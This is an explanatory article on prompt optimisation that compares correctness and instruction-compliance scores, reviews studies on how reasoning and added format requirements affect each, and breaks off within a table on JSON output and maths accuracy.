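# Correctness versus instruction compliance in prompt optimisation, and how Pareto selection handles the trade-off

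## What do correctness and compliance mean when a prompt is optimised?

A prompt is the text that tells a language model what to do, and its wording affects how well the model does it. A prompt optimiser is a program that writes new versions of a prompt, tries them on sample tasks with known answers, and keeps the version with the best score. The score is usually accuracy, but people who deploy a model tend to want more than right answers. They may also need output that their software can read, sources, or refusals on certain subjects, and they put these instructions in the same prompt that the optimiser is free to rewrite.

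### One prompt, two scores

A company might run a question-answering service that gives a model a question and ten paragraphs of text and asks for an answer drawn from those paragraphs. The company also has four requirements for the reply. It must be a single JSON object (a plain-text format of named fields that other programs can read) and nothing else. It must cite the titles of the paragraphs that support the answer, using only titles that appear in the input. If the paragraphs do not contain enough information, the model must write "UNANSWERABLE". The answer must be no longer than 20 words. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, gave a prompt with these four requirements to three optimisers.

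The company here is the *operator*, meaning whoever deploys a model and writes its *system prompt*. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's AI models should behave, uses "operator" in much the same way. Each of the four demands is a *requirement*, meaning one instruction in the prompt about how the output must look or how the model must behave.

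Now a question. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, published about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia text, most of which a reader can answer only by combining more than one document. One of them asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album *Apple* came out. The paragraph titled "Mother Love Bone" identifies this member as the singer Andrew Wood. The paragraph titled "Return to Olympus" links Wood to an earlier band, Malfunkshun, which is the answer. Here are three outputs that a model might produce:

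| Output | Right answer? | JSON only | Valid citations | 20 words or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object with the answer "Malfunkshun", citing both paragraphs | yes | pass | pass | pass |
| Two sentences working out who Andrew Wood was, then the same object | yes | **fail** | pass | pass |
| An object with the answer "Pearl Jam", citing both paragraphs | **no** | pass | pass | pass |

The output with the two opening sentences is correct but non-compliant. The "Pearl Jam" output follows every instruction the operator gave about form, but its answer is wrong.

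Whether the output with the preamble counts as correct depends on the grader. Han and Kim took the answer from the first JSON object anywhere in the output, so a preamble did not affect the correctness score. Their format check required the whole output to parse as JSON. If they had graded answers as strictly as format, the same output would have scored zero on both. Part of the gap between correctness and compliance therefore comes from how leniently correctness is measured.

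The *correctness score* of a prompt is the share of test items on which the model solves the task. For a prompt $p$ and $n$ test items,

$$C(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mu(y_i, m_i),$$

where $y_i$ is the model's output on item $i$, $m_i$ is the reference answer, and $\mu$ is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The *compliance score* is the share of applicable checks on requirements that the outputs pass:

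$$K(p) = \frac{\text{checks passed}}{\text{checks that apply}}.$$

Compliance counts only the applicable requirements because some requirements concern only some items. The UNANSWERABLE rule does not apply to the Mother Love Bone question, which has an answer in the text, so only three of the four checks apply. The output with the preamble scores 1 for correctness and 2/3 for compliance, and the "Pearl Jam" output scores 0 for correctness and 3/3 for compliance.

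Compliance can also be counted per instruction or per prompt. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a short program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. They report the share of single instructions that a model follows and the share of prompts on which it follows every instruction. The second share was lower for both models they tested (about 77% against 84% for GPT-4 in 2023), and it matters more when a single fault makes an output useless. They also report a "loose" version of each score, which accepts an output if it would pass without its asterisks, its first line or its last line, so a one-line preamble before a JSON object would not fail. The distinction between correctness and compliance fits IFEval poorly because following instructions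 is the task, and an essay full of false statements could get full marks.

Many requirements cannot be checked by a short program. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three applications, including a travel adviser that should mention visa rules. They checked outputs with a script where they could and used a second language model as judge for the rest. The judge's verdicts matched human ones 95.6% of the time on average. That is good agreement, but a judge with that error rate cannot establish which of two prompts is better when their scores differ by only a point or two.

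The visa rule applies only to trips abroad, and an average can easily hide failures on conditional rules like this. Suppose that one question in ten in the company's test set is unanswerable. Every answer is checked for format, citation and length, but only a tenth are also checked for abstention, for an average of 3.1 checks per item. A prompt under which the model *never* writes UNANSWERABLE therefore loses only about 3 points of compliance score (0.1 out of 3.1), though the operator might consider it unusable. A single compliance score is useful for comparing prompts, but anyone who relies on it should also look at each requirement separately.

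### The optimiser's loop

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, wrote down a general procedure that covers most prompt optimisers. The operator supplies a *seed prompt* to start from, a set of example items, and a metric. Then the optimiser repeats four steps until its budget runs out:

1. **Propose.** A language model (often a stronger one than the model that does the task) writes a new version of the prompt.
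2. **Run.** The task model answers a batch of example items under the new prompt.
3. **Score.** The metric grades each output, and the optimiser averages the grades.
4. **Select.** The optimiser records the score and uses it to decide which prompts to keep and what to try next.

At the end it returns the prompt with the best score. In symbols, it looks for

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} \; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,m)\in D} \mu\big(f(p,x),\, m\big),$$

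where $D$ is the set of example items and $f(p,x)$ is the model's output on input $x$ under prompt $p$. With $\mu$ set to accuracy, this is the correctness score and nothing else. No term in the formula stands for the citations or the JSON. If two prompts are equally accurate and only one of them keeps the model to the format, the formula gives no reason to prefer it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, note that many studies optimise a single metric in this way even though the goals of a prompt often compete.

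Optimisers differ most in how they propose new prompts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser of the same name, short for Genetic-Pareto. It takes an earlier prompt from a pool, shows a language model the transcripts, scores and written feedback from a few runs, and has the model rewrite the prompt to fix what went wrong. MIPROv2, a version of the MIPRO optimiser by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, has a model draft candidate instructions from summaries of the data and the program. It then uses a statistical model of past scores to search for the best combination of instructions and worked examples. In *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), a model criticises the outputs, turns the criticism into advice about the prompt, and rewrites the prompt accordingly. The optimiser keeps the new version only if it does better on a separate validation set.

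Optimisation can change a prompt drastically. For one step of a HotpotQA system, Agrawal and colleagues started GEPA from a single line that named the input and output fields, and GEPA produced most of a page of advice on how to write a search query. An operator's requirements are just more text in the seed prompt, so they survive such a rewrite only if the proposing model keeps them, which it may well do. GEPA and TextGrad also pass written feedback to the proposing model, and that feedback can mention a broken requirement if the operator has written a check for it.

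### A requirement in the prompt and a requirement obeyed

Looking for a requirement in the new prompt is a weak test of whether it survived optimisation.

In a counting task from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, the seed prompt required the last line of the response to have the form "Answer:" followed by a number. The optimised prompt still contains that pattern, but it calls for the final answer to be "clearly indicated" in this format and no longer mentions the last line. Accuracy, the only measure used, rose from 77.8% to 91.9%, so the edit counted as an improvement. A text search for "Answer:" would suggest that the requirement was still in place, but a program that reads only the last line of each response might start to fail.

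Keeping an instruction word for word does not guarantee that the model will follow it as often, because the rest of the prompt has changed. Han and Kim searched their optimised prompts for the key phrase of each requirement and found it in 61 of 63 cases, but in 27 of those 61 the outputs broke the requirement more often than before optimisation. These results came from tests with a tight limit on output length, which matters a great deal. As in the counting example, the search also could not detect whether the optimiser had softened a requirement or contradicted it elsewhere in the prompt.

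Conversely, a model may satisfy a requirement that the prompt doesn't state. In 41.1% of the cases that Yang, Shi and colleagues tested, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This was especially common for format requirements, such as opening with a short summary. An optimiser could delete a sentence stating such a requirement without any loss of compliance, at least for now. But the same study found that compliance with a requirement was almost twice as likely to drop sharply under a new model version when the prompt left the requirement unstated.

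Compliance has to be measured on outputs, because reading the prompt shows only what the operator asked for. It is a property of the prompt together with a particular model and its settings.

### Compatible, interfering, in direct conflict

When an optimiser improves a prompt's accuracy, the risk to compliance depends on how the requirement relates to the task. The two can be related in three ways, and the company's prompt can illustrate two of them.

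A requirement is **compatible** with correctness when obeying it does not reduce correctness and may increase it. The UNANSWERABLE rule is compatible with accuracy on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with more than 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, *Know What You Don't Know*, 2018). For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, but it does name the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is a plausible wrong answer. The official scoring gives 1 for abstaining on such questions and 0 for anything else. A model that writes UNANSWERABLE therefore follows the operator's rule and earns the point, so optimising for this score favours strengthening the rule.

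But this holds only while the score includes unanswerable items. Han and Kim gave their optimisers only answerable questions, on which the same rule can never earn a point and can lose some if the model abstains too readily. Whether a requirement is compatible depends on how it matches the items the operator chose to score, and an operator can change those items without noticing.

**Interference** is a loss on one goal even though the model is able to produce an output that satisfies both. The JSON-only rule is an example. The Mother Love Bone question takes two steps, and a model may do better if it first writes out that the dead singer was Andrew Wood, but doing so breaks the rule. The output in the first row of the table is correct and follows the rule, so the two goals are compatible and the difficulty lies in how the model reaches the answer.

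The clause about ability matters because a small model might never find "Malfunkshun" unless it writes out the middle step. No rewording of the prompt will then get the perfect output from that model, even though such an output exists. A stronger model might not need to write out the step. Interference can therefore shrink or disappear when the operator changes models, even if the task and the requirement stay the same.

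Correctness and compliance are **in direct conflict** when no output can satisfy both the correctness measure and the requirement. Anthropic gives the example of an airline whose system prompt includes the rule "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." The airline may have a good reason, such as not wanting to seem to predict delays. Suppose that 5% of the questions in its test set ask about the weather, and that the metric gives a point for answering them. A prompt under which the model always obeys the rule then cannot score above 95% for correctness, however long the optimiser searches. If the airline means its rule, declining to discuss the weather is the right answer, and the sensible fix is to change the test set so that the metric counts it as correct.

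Interference and direct conflict can be hard to tell apart at first. Zhou and colleagues, explaining why they could not combine IFEval's instructions at random, mention a request for five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. A model can pass both checks by writing five paragraphs of three words each, though a measure of usefulness would probably fail the result. A practical way to classify a doubtful case is to take a few items on which the two scores disagree and try to write, by hand, an output that passes both. If nobody can, the conflict is direct.

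The size of the trade-off depends on which of the three relations holds. If the requirement is compatible with correctness, there is no trade-off, and optimising for accuracy may also raise compliance. In a direct conflict, the share of conflicting items fixes the size of the trade-off, and no optimiser can reduce it. Interference varies with the model, the wording and how much room the model has to write, so it is the only relation where a better search could find a prompt that does well on both scores.

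## Why can more careful reasoning make a model follow instructions less well?

A prompt optimiser can raise accuracy by finding a wording that makes the model reason before it answers. Han and Kim found that 38.9% of outputs under GEPA's prompts opened with a passage of reasoning, although the prompts still asked for only JSON. Writing out the steps helps with questions like the one about Mother Love Bone, but it can also make a model worse at following its other instructions. Studies disagree about how often this happens.

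Models reason in two ways. In *chain-of-thought prompting*, the prompt asks the model to write out its steps, which become part of the output. Many newer models also have *built-in thinking*. Their developers trained them to write a reasoning trace between special markers, and software removes the trace before passing on the answer. A prompt optimiser can easily add or delete a request for steps, but built-in thinking is usually a setting that the operator switches on or off outside the prompt.

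### How reasoning can break a requirement

The simplest problem is stray text, like the preamble about Andrew Wood that broke the JSON-only rule. Each extra sentence also raises the risk of breaking other requirements that cover the whole output, such as a ban on commas or a maximum length. Built-in thinking avoids this as long as the software removes the reasoning trace from the output.

The distance between the instruction and the answer may also matter. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Without reasoning, the answer starts right after the prompt. After 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the instruction to use at most 20 words is 2,000 tokens back, and the nearest text is the model's own reasoning.

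A related explanation involves *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Reasoning adds tokens that take a share of this weight, which can leave less for the operator's instructions. The distance explanation probably describes much the same effect in terms of position.

### Chain-of-thought prompts and compliance

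In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions that combine several linked requirements. Each model answered once with the plain instruction and once with a prompt that told it to think step by step about the requirements, write its thinking after the label "THINK:", and then answer.

Of the 14 models with reported results, 13 did worse on IFEval when prompted to reason, and all 14 did worse on ComplexBench. Most of the losses on IFEval were between 3 and 9 percentage points. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, lost the most, falling from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each lost less than a point.

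The study also tests built-in thinking in two comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without thinking and 90.2% with it, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2% against 83.3% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. These small drops don't establish that built-in thinking does less harm than a reasoning prompt, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 also lost very little on IFEval under the reasoning prompt and may simply be stronger models. The DeepSeek comparison is also loose because R1 had extra training.

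Li, Yu and colleagues read the outputs to see what went wrong. Reasoning sometimes helped. When asked for a cover letter ending with exactly "Call me at 631-481-4867", Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop when it answered directly but left it out when it reasoned first. In other cases the model planned the content well but broke a mechanical rule. One prompt asked for a hotel advertisement without commas, preceded by a word-for-word copy of the request. Claude noted both requirements in its reasoning, but then copied one more sentence of the request than it had when answering directly, and that sentence contained a comma.

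In one of the study's examples, the task was to write an Italian haiku without commas. The haiku had none, but the reasoning before it did, and the output counted as a failure even though the study was supposed to grade only the answer. If the checks often covered the reasoning too, part of the reported drop in compliance comes from text that a short program could remove. It is unclear how large that part is.

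To test the attention explanation, the researchers measured *constraint attention*, the average weight on the words of the prompt that state a requirement. At layer $l$ of the model and step $t$ of the output, it is

$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)},$$

where $C$ is the set of tokens that state requirements and $a_j^{(l,t)}$ is the weight on token $j$. They averaged this over the answer, with and without reasoning, and compared the two. In two small models, constraint attention was usually lower after reasoning. The drop was larger on average where reasoning had broken a requirement than where it had repaired one.

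The drop alone is weak evidence, because attention weights add up to 1 and a few hundred tokens of reasoning will take weight from every part of the prompt, even when this does no harm. The gap between the good and bad cases is more informative, but it is still only a correlation. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) links failures at the task to *too much* attention to constraints. Both findings could be right if the task and the constraints compete for the same attention.

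This study provides less support for the distance explanation. If distance were the main cause, longer reasoning should do more harm, but the correlation between reasoning length and its effect on compliance was close to zero for nearly every model (between −0.18 and 0.15).

Li, Yu and colleagues then tried four remedies. The results below are relative to the reasoning prompt alone.

| Remedy | How it works | IFEval | ComplexBench |
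|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | The prompt includes three or four corrected answers | from 8 points better to 33 points worse | mixed |
| Self-reflection | The model checks its answer and may revise it | better for 11 of 14 models | worse for 10 of 14 |
| Self-selective reasoning | The model first decides whether to reason | better for 10 of 14 | better for all 14 |
| Classifier-selective reasoning | A separately trained model decides whether to reason | better for nearly all | better for nearly all |

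The classifier was the most reliable method, but an operator should also compare it with not reasoning at all. It brought Llama 3 8B back up to 69.7% on IFEval, below the model's 75.2% without reasoning, and most of the other models also stayed slightly below their original scores. Leaving out the reasoning prompt would have been simpler on this benchmark. IFEval has no hard questions, so this would not have reduced accuracy there, but it doesn't help an operator whose task needs reasoning. Self-reflection looks more promising for such a task, at least with capable models and simple requirements. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 92.1% and Qwen2.5 7B from 57.7% to 74.3%, both above their scores without reasoning, but it requires a second call to the model.

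### Longer reasoning on maths problems

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark that comes closer to the operator's problem because its tasks have both right answers and requirements. It has 420 maths problems, from primary-school exercises to competition questions, each with one, two or three requirements that a program can check, such as answering in Chinese or ending with a given phrase. Of the 23 reasoning models tested, the most compliant, Qwen3-14B, met every requirement on only 50.7% of the problems.

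For four of the weaker models, the researchers sorted outputs by whether the answer was correct and whether it met every requirement. Outputs that managed both were rarer than outputs that managed only one or only the other. Fu and colleagues took this as a sign that models often sacrifice one goal to achieve the other, but the pattern doesn't establish that. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32.1% of the problems and met all requirements on 27.9%. If the two had nothing to do with each other, its outputs would divide as follows:

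| | All requirements met | Some requirement broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 9.0% | 23.2% |
| **Incorrect** | 18.9% | 49.0% |

Success at both is the rarest outcome here even without a trade-off. This happens whenever both success rates are below 50%, as they are for three of the four models. A share of double successes below the product of the two rates, which is 9.0% in this example, would be evidence of a trade-off.

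Fu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning length are more useful. Models complied less when they reasoned for longer, but the difficulty of the problems could explain this, since models also complied less on the harder sets. So the researchers forced one small model to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. The share of requirements it met on primary-school problems fell steadily as they increased the forced continuations from two to eight. This suggests that longer reasoning can itself reduce compliance, though a model forced to continue after it has finished may not behave like one that needs the extra steps.

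Repeating the requirements at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, raised the share of problems on which Qwen3-32B met every requirement from 43.8% to 59.3%, as the distance explanation would predict. But its correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. A distilled 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gained about 4.5 points of compliance and lost 9 points of correctness. The experiment cannot show whether compliance rose because the requirements were closer to the answer or because they were repeated, since repetition might improve compliance wherever it appears. For an operator, the loss of correctness matters more than which explanation is right.

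The two 2025 studies disagree about the effect of reasoning length, possibly because planning a short piece of text takes much less reasoning than solving a competition problem. The distance between the instruction and the answer may therefore matter only for competition problems.

### Built-in thinking moves the errors around

An average can hide large changes in opposite directions. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran five Qwen3 models on IFEval with thinking switched on and off. He kept the weights and task text the same and removed the thinking before grading, so neither extra training nor stray thinking text could affect the comparison.

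Thinking lowered the share of fully compliant answers by 0.55 to 3.52 points in the Qwen3 models. In four models from another family, Hunyuan, the share stayed level or rose by up to 3.33 points. These changes are small, but 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail in the Qwen3 models, and 19% to 24% did in Hunyuan. With Qwen3-14B, thinking repaired 4.8% of the prompts and broke 5.4%, a *net regression* (newly broken items minus newly repaired ones, as a share of all items) of only 0.6 points. Some of these switches would probably follow any small change to a prompt, so they should not all count as effects of thinking.

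The pattern across types of requirement is harder to put down to chance. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 types into three classes:

| Class | Typical requirements | Change with thinking, Qwen3 | Change with thinking, Hunyuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | word count, letter frequency, number of highlighted sections | +5.3 points | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Precision (9 types) | no commas, all capitals, an exact ending, a word-for-word copy | −8.5 points | −5.3 to −9.6 |
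| Neutral (11 types) | JSON format, keywords, number of bullet points | +0.6 points | +1.6 to +4.1 |

Planning requirements apply to the whole answer, and a reasoning trace gives the model space to count and arrange its parts. Precision requirements can fail on a single token, and reasoning beforehand doesn't prevent a later slip. The Qwen3 results cannot confirm this split, because the study chose the classes partly by looking at which types of requirement improved or worsened in those models. The split therefore has to be tested on the Hunyuan models, all four of which gained on planning and lost on precision. The exact sizes of these changes can't be compared with Qwen3's because the study averaged them differently.

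Longer answers explain much of the loss on precision. Thinking barely changed the typical length of an answer, but it produced some very long ones. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to about 2. This probably understates the effect, since it leaves out the cases where thinking lengthened the answer most.

Planning in the reasoning trace also does not always carry over to the answer. Qwen3-4B had to write a staff evaluation form with fewer than six uses of the letter *i*. It counted carefully in its trace, settled on five, and ended its reply with a note giving that total, but the reply contained 69. The model had counted the letters in the headings but not in the text under them.

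The split also conflicts with some individual cases in the earlier study. The cover letter improved with reasoning, but exact endings got worse on average in Qwen3. Individual transcripts can show how a failure happens, but they don't reliably show which requirements are at risk.

The company in the earlier example has a JSON rule, which is in the neutral class, and a word limit, which is closest to planning. Built-in thinking would probably not harm compliance with either much. IFEval has no instructions comparable to the company's rules on citations and unanswerable questions.

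### Results from newer models

Whether reasoning makes a model better or worse at following instructions depends on the model and the requirement. The broad claim from 2025 that reasoning makes models worse at this does not hold for newer models.

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested facts and format together on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists. The model has to choose a plain list for simple questions and a list with sub-points for questions that ask for details about each item. The factual score rewards correct items and penalises missing or invented ones.

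| Model | Facts, thinking off → on | Perfect format, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 → 37.9 | 77.4% → 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.7 → 38.3 | 76.2% → 70.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 → 36.2 | 63.9% → 60.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 14.8 → 18.3 | 70.3% → 95.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 13.4 → 18.2 | 49.8% → 90.0% |

Thinking improved factual accuracy in every model, but it made format compliance worse in the three closed models and much better in the open ones. The main change for Claude was that it chose the wrong kind of list in 16.2% of outputs, up from 7.5%, which is an error of judgement rather than punctuation. GPT-5.4 mini more often gave fewer than the required three items. It may have left out items that it doubted after thinking, in which case the better facts and worse format would have the same cause. The two goals are clearly compatible on this task, though, since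 Gemini 3.1 Pro with thinking on had the best factual score of any model tested and followed the format on 97.7% of questions.

Reasoning helps most when a model has to work out what the instructions require. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models short programming problems with 12 style rules of different priority, many of which contradicted each other. An answer passed only if the code worked and obeyed every rule that took precedence. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the problems without reasoning and 60.9% at high reasoning effort.

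The gains are smaller for ordinary instructions. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared full with minimal thinking in four models, on 1,645 conversations that people had written to be difficult. Full thinking raised every model's average score, by 0.2 to 7.5 points. On instructions in the system prompt, which the operator writes, three models' scores changed by less than a point, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by 4.6.

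Thinking can improve or worsen instruction following even in a single model. Qwen3-32B scored 2.2 points lower on IFEval with thinking on. But *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), an entry in a competition to detect evasive answers by politicians, found that the same model produced unusable output 38% of the time without thinking and almost never with it. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) also found that, with thinking on, Qwen3 models were better at following instructions that go against conventions they had learned in training. Operators therefore have to measure the effect on their own model and requirements.

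### What a prompt can change

Some of the loss in these studies comes from training, which a prompt optimiser cannot undo. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on long worked solutions, its average accuracy on maths benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 23.1%, but the share of MathIF problems on which it met every requirement fell from 16.0% to 7.9%. Only the weights had changed, so the prompts did not cause the drop. If an operator sees a similar drop after moving to a reasoning model, the cause may be the model's training rather than the new wording of the prompt.

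The prompt influences, but does not fully control, whether the model reasons in the visible output. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) studies models that keep reasoning after the prompt tells them not to. Reasoning can also move between the visible output and the hidden trace. With thinking off, the Claude models that Zhang and colleagues tested worked through the conflicting style rules in their replies. At low thinking effort, they stopped doing so and their scores fell. Their scores recovered at higher effort.

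A prompt can also include an instruction to restate the requirements just before the answer, or to check a draft against them. An optimiser can easily try both, but restating the requirements resembles the repetition that lowered Qwen3-32B's correctness by 6 points, so the operator would need to watch both the correctness and compliance scores.

For the JSON-only rule, the best remedy may be for the operator to switch on built-in thinking rather than change the prompt. The model could then use the hidden trace to work out who Andrew Wood was, so a visible preamble should add less accuracy, and the optimiser would be less likely to select prompts that produce one. This is a plausible guess, because Han and Kim did not test reasoning separately from the other changes in their prompts.

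## Why can extra instructions make answers less accurate?

Extra instructions can also make answers less accurate. A model that answers the Mother Love Bone question correctly when given only the question and the paragraphs may get it wrong when it must also return JSON, cite titles and stay under 20 words. An optimiser that selects only for accuracy may then weaken those rules to improve its results.

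### Adding requirements that the model already meets

If accuracy drops after an operator adds a requirement, the requirement may simply have made the task harder. No model can answer the question well if the operator bans the word "Malfunkshun". In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Yunjia Qi and colleagues get round this problem with a measure called SustainScore:

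1. Give the model a set of tasks without requirements, and keep only the tasks it solves.
2. Find things that each correct answer already did, and turn them into requirements. If a maths solution used two linear equations and ran to 80 words, these become a rule about method and a rule about length.
3. Add five such requirements to the task, one each for length, keywords, style, method and structure.
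4. Run the model again and count how many tasks it still solves.

In symbols,

$$\text{SustainScore}(M) = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{succ}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{succ}}} J_x\big(M(x \oplus C_x)\big),$$

where $X_{\text{succ}}$ is the set of tasks that model $M$ solved at first, $C_x$ is the set of requirements taken from its answer to task $x$, and $x \oplus C_x$ is the task with those requirements added. $J_x$ is 1 if the output solves the task and 0 if it doesn't.

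The requirements are extracted from a correct answer the model has already written, so any loss in accuracy comes from interference and not direct conflict. But in a manual check of 200 extracted requirements, five did not match the original answer. At that rate, about one in eight tasks with five requirements would have at least one that the original answer did not meet ($1 - 0.975^5 \approx 0.12$).

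All 21 models lost some of their successes. These five cover the range:

| Model | Maths | Multi-hop questions | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.3% | 70.6% | 42.8% | 67.9% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |

The Mother Love Bone question is an example of a multi-hop question, and a third of the multi-hop questions came from HotpotQA. GLM-Z1-32B had the worst code result of any model even though it follows over 90% of the instructions in IFEval, so a model that is good at following instructions can evidently still have this kind of loss. In a separate test on maths problems, models included the required keywords more than 94% of the time on average but kept only 84% of their correct answers.

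### How much of the loss comes from the requirements?

SustainScore can only go down, because it starts from tasks that the model has solved. Some of those successes were lucky, and almost any change to the prompt will lose a few of them. Qi and colleagues tested this in maths by rewording the tasks to make them as long as the versions with requirements, without changing their meaning. Subtracting one result from the other gives the part of the loss that the requirements add:

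| Model | Kept, longer wording | Kept, five requirements | Added loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | 90.3% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 91.3% | 4.2 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7% | 91.1% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 87.2% | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 86.5% | 6.2 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9% | 89.9% | 8.0 |

Qwen2.5-14B lost 9.7% of its successes, but less than a third of that loss is due to the requirements. The requirements account for most of GLM-Z1-32B's loss. The tests on multi-hop questions and code had no rewording control. Losses there are often far larger than any that rewording caused in maths, so the requirements probably do harm, but the exact amount is unknown.

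A low SustainScore also doesn't necessarily mean lower accuracy, because the measure leaves out tasks that the model solves only with the requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 45.1% of the multi-hop questions correctly without the requirements, and losing 15% of those would lower its accuracy by 6.8 points. If the requirements also helped it solve one in eight of the questions it had missed, its accuracy would stay about the same.

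An exact-match grader also marked some outputs wrong when the core solution was right but the model had left out a unit or written the answer in a different format. These failures were especially common in models that write out their reasoning.

When the researchers added one requirement at a time, the smaller models kept about 77% of their successes with a length or keyword rule and 85% with a rule about structure. Keyword rules did the most damage in code, where requiring or banning a word can change how a program works. They also tried putting the requirements first, telling the model to prioritise correctness, and telling it to think before answering. None of these helped consistently, and the instruction to think first lowered GLM-Z1-32B's score in maths from 89.9% to 77.9%. An optimiser can try many more than three wordings, so these results don't rule out a better one.

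Extra instructions can also make newer models less accurate. *SciMIF* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B were more accurate without added requirements in most scientific fields, although some of those requirements may have made the questions harder. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, combined formatting rules with standard tasks and found that compliance fell by 2% to 21%, and that one model's accuracy on primary-school maths fell from 93% to 27%.

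### Does asking for JSON make a model reason worse?

Researchers have argued about this since 2024. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON or similar formats, and that stricter formats generally did more harm. But JSON often helped with classification, such as choosing one of 49 diagnoses. Some of the harm came from the order of the fields. In a puzzle about joining the last letters of four names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before reasoning.

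In November 2024, Will Kurt of .txt, which makes structured-output software, blamed bad prompts in his reply, *Say What You Mean*. One prompt contained the instruction to "use the tool" but no mention of JSON or the field names. Kurt fixed the prompts and ran the same ones with and without enforced structure. Llama 3 8B then did slightly better with enforced structure on all three reasoning tasks, for example 77% against 73% on the letter puzzle.

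The company has a commercial interest in this result, but Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reproduced it. In Castillo's tests of GPT-4o mini, however, the model did about equally well with and without JSON on two of the tasks. On a task that involved tracking shuffled objects, it scored 95% in plain text and 90% with enforced JSON. With three worked examples in the prompt, it scored 93% in plain text and 66% with enforced JSON.

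These studies don't establish whether the harm comes from asking for a format or from enforcing it. Enforcement usually means *constrained decoding*, in which software blocks any next token that would break the format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two effects separately. In six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by about 4 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. In three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano), asking for a format did not lower accuracy on average.

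The format probably lowers accuracy by changing how much the model writes before it answers. Structured outputs were shorter than plain ones in 71% of cases, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most. When the model answered in plain text and then converted its answer to the format in a second call, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in only 2. Built-in thinking raised accuracy in 43 and lowered it in 11.

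Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a much larger loss in Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models that Lee and colleagues had found to be unaffected. The size of the JSON form explains a lot of the difference. These are Fan's accuracy figures on hard competition maths:

| Output | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, step by step | 86.0% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
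| JSON, answer only | 89.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| JSON, one field for reasoning | 90.3% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| JSON, list of steps | 86.0% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| JSON, long nested form | 55.3% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

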